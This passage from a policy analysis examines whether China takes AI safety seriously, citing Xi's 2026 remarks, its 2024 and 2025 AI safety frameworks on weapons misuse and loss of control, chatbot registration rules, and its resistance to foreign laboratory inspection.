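China's concern about controlling AI has also lasted. It called for human control in 2023, for "controllability" in 2025 and for measures against loss of control in 2026. Opening a conference in July 2026, Xi asked how people could get along with thinking machines, according to Yicai Global's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). He could easily have talked only about growth, since the conference promotes an industry worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) a year, by Xinhua's figures. American officials moved away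 from this concern for much of that period, though the United States, unlike China, had a change of government.

China's domestic documents are better evidence of its concern about AI safety than its speeches are. In September 2024 the national committee on cybersecurity standards published an AI safety framework to put the Initiative into practice. It covers the misuse of AI to make weapons and the possibility that AI could escape human control. A year later the committee issued a new version that gave more attention to loss of control. A government concerned only with its image abroad would have had less reason to put these dangers into guidance for its own companies, though the framework is not binding.

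China's binding AI rules mostly address matters other than dangers such as biological weapons. Companies must carry out a security assessment and register a chatbot with regulators before offering it to the public, which takes time and money. Beijing is therefore willing to slow its own companies for a danger it takes seriously, but censorship alone would explain most of that burden. There is no public case of Chinese regulators holding back a model because it might help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic also found that most leading Chinese laboratories had not published safety test results, which Beijing could have required without asking Washington for anything.

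China has offered less on checks by outsiders than on any other issue. The Initiative calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and the Action Plan calls for sharing information about threats. Neither document proposes foreign inspection of laboratories, and China's emphasis on sovereignty would make inspection harder to accept. China also has a practical reason to refuse, because inspectors from a country that restricts its access to chips might look for ways to tighten those restrictions.
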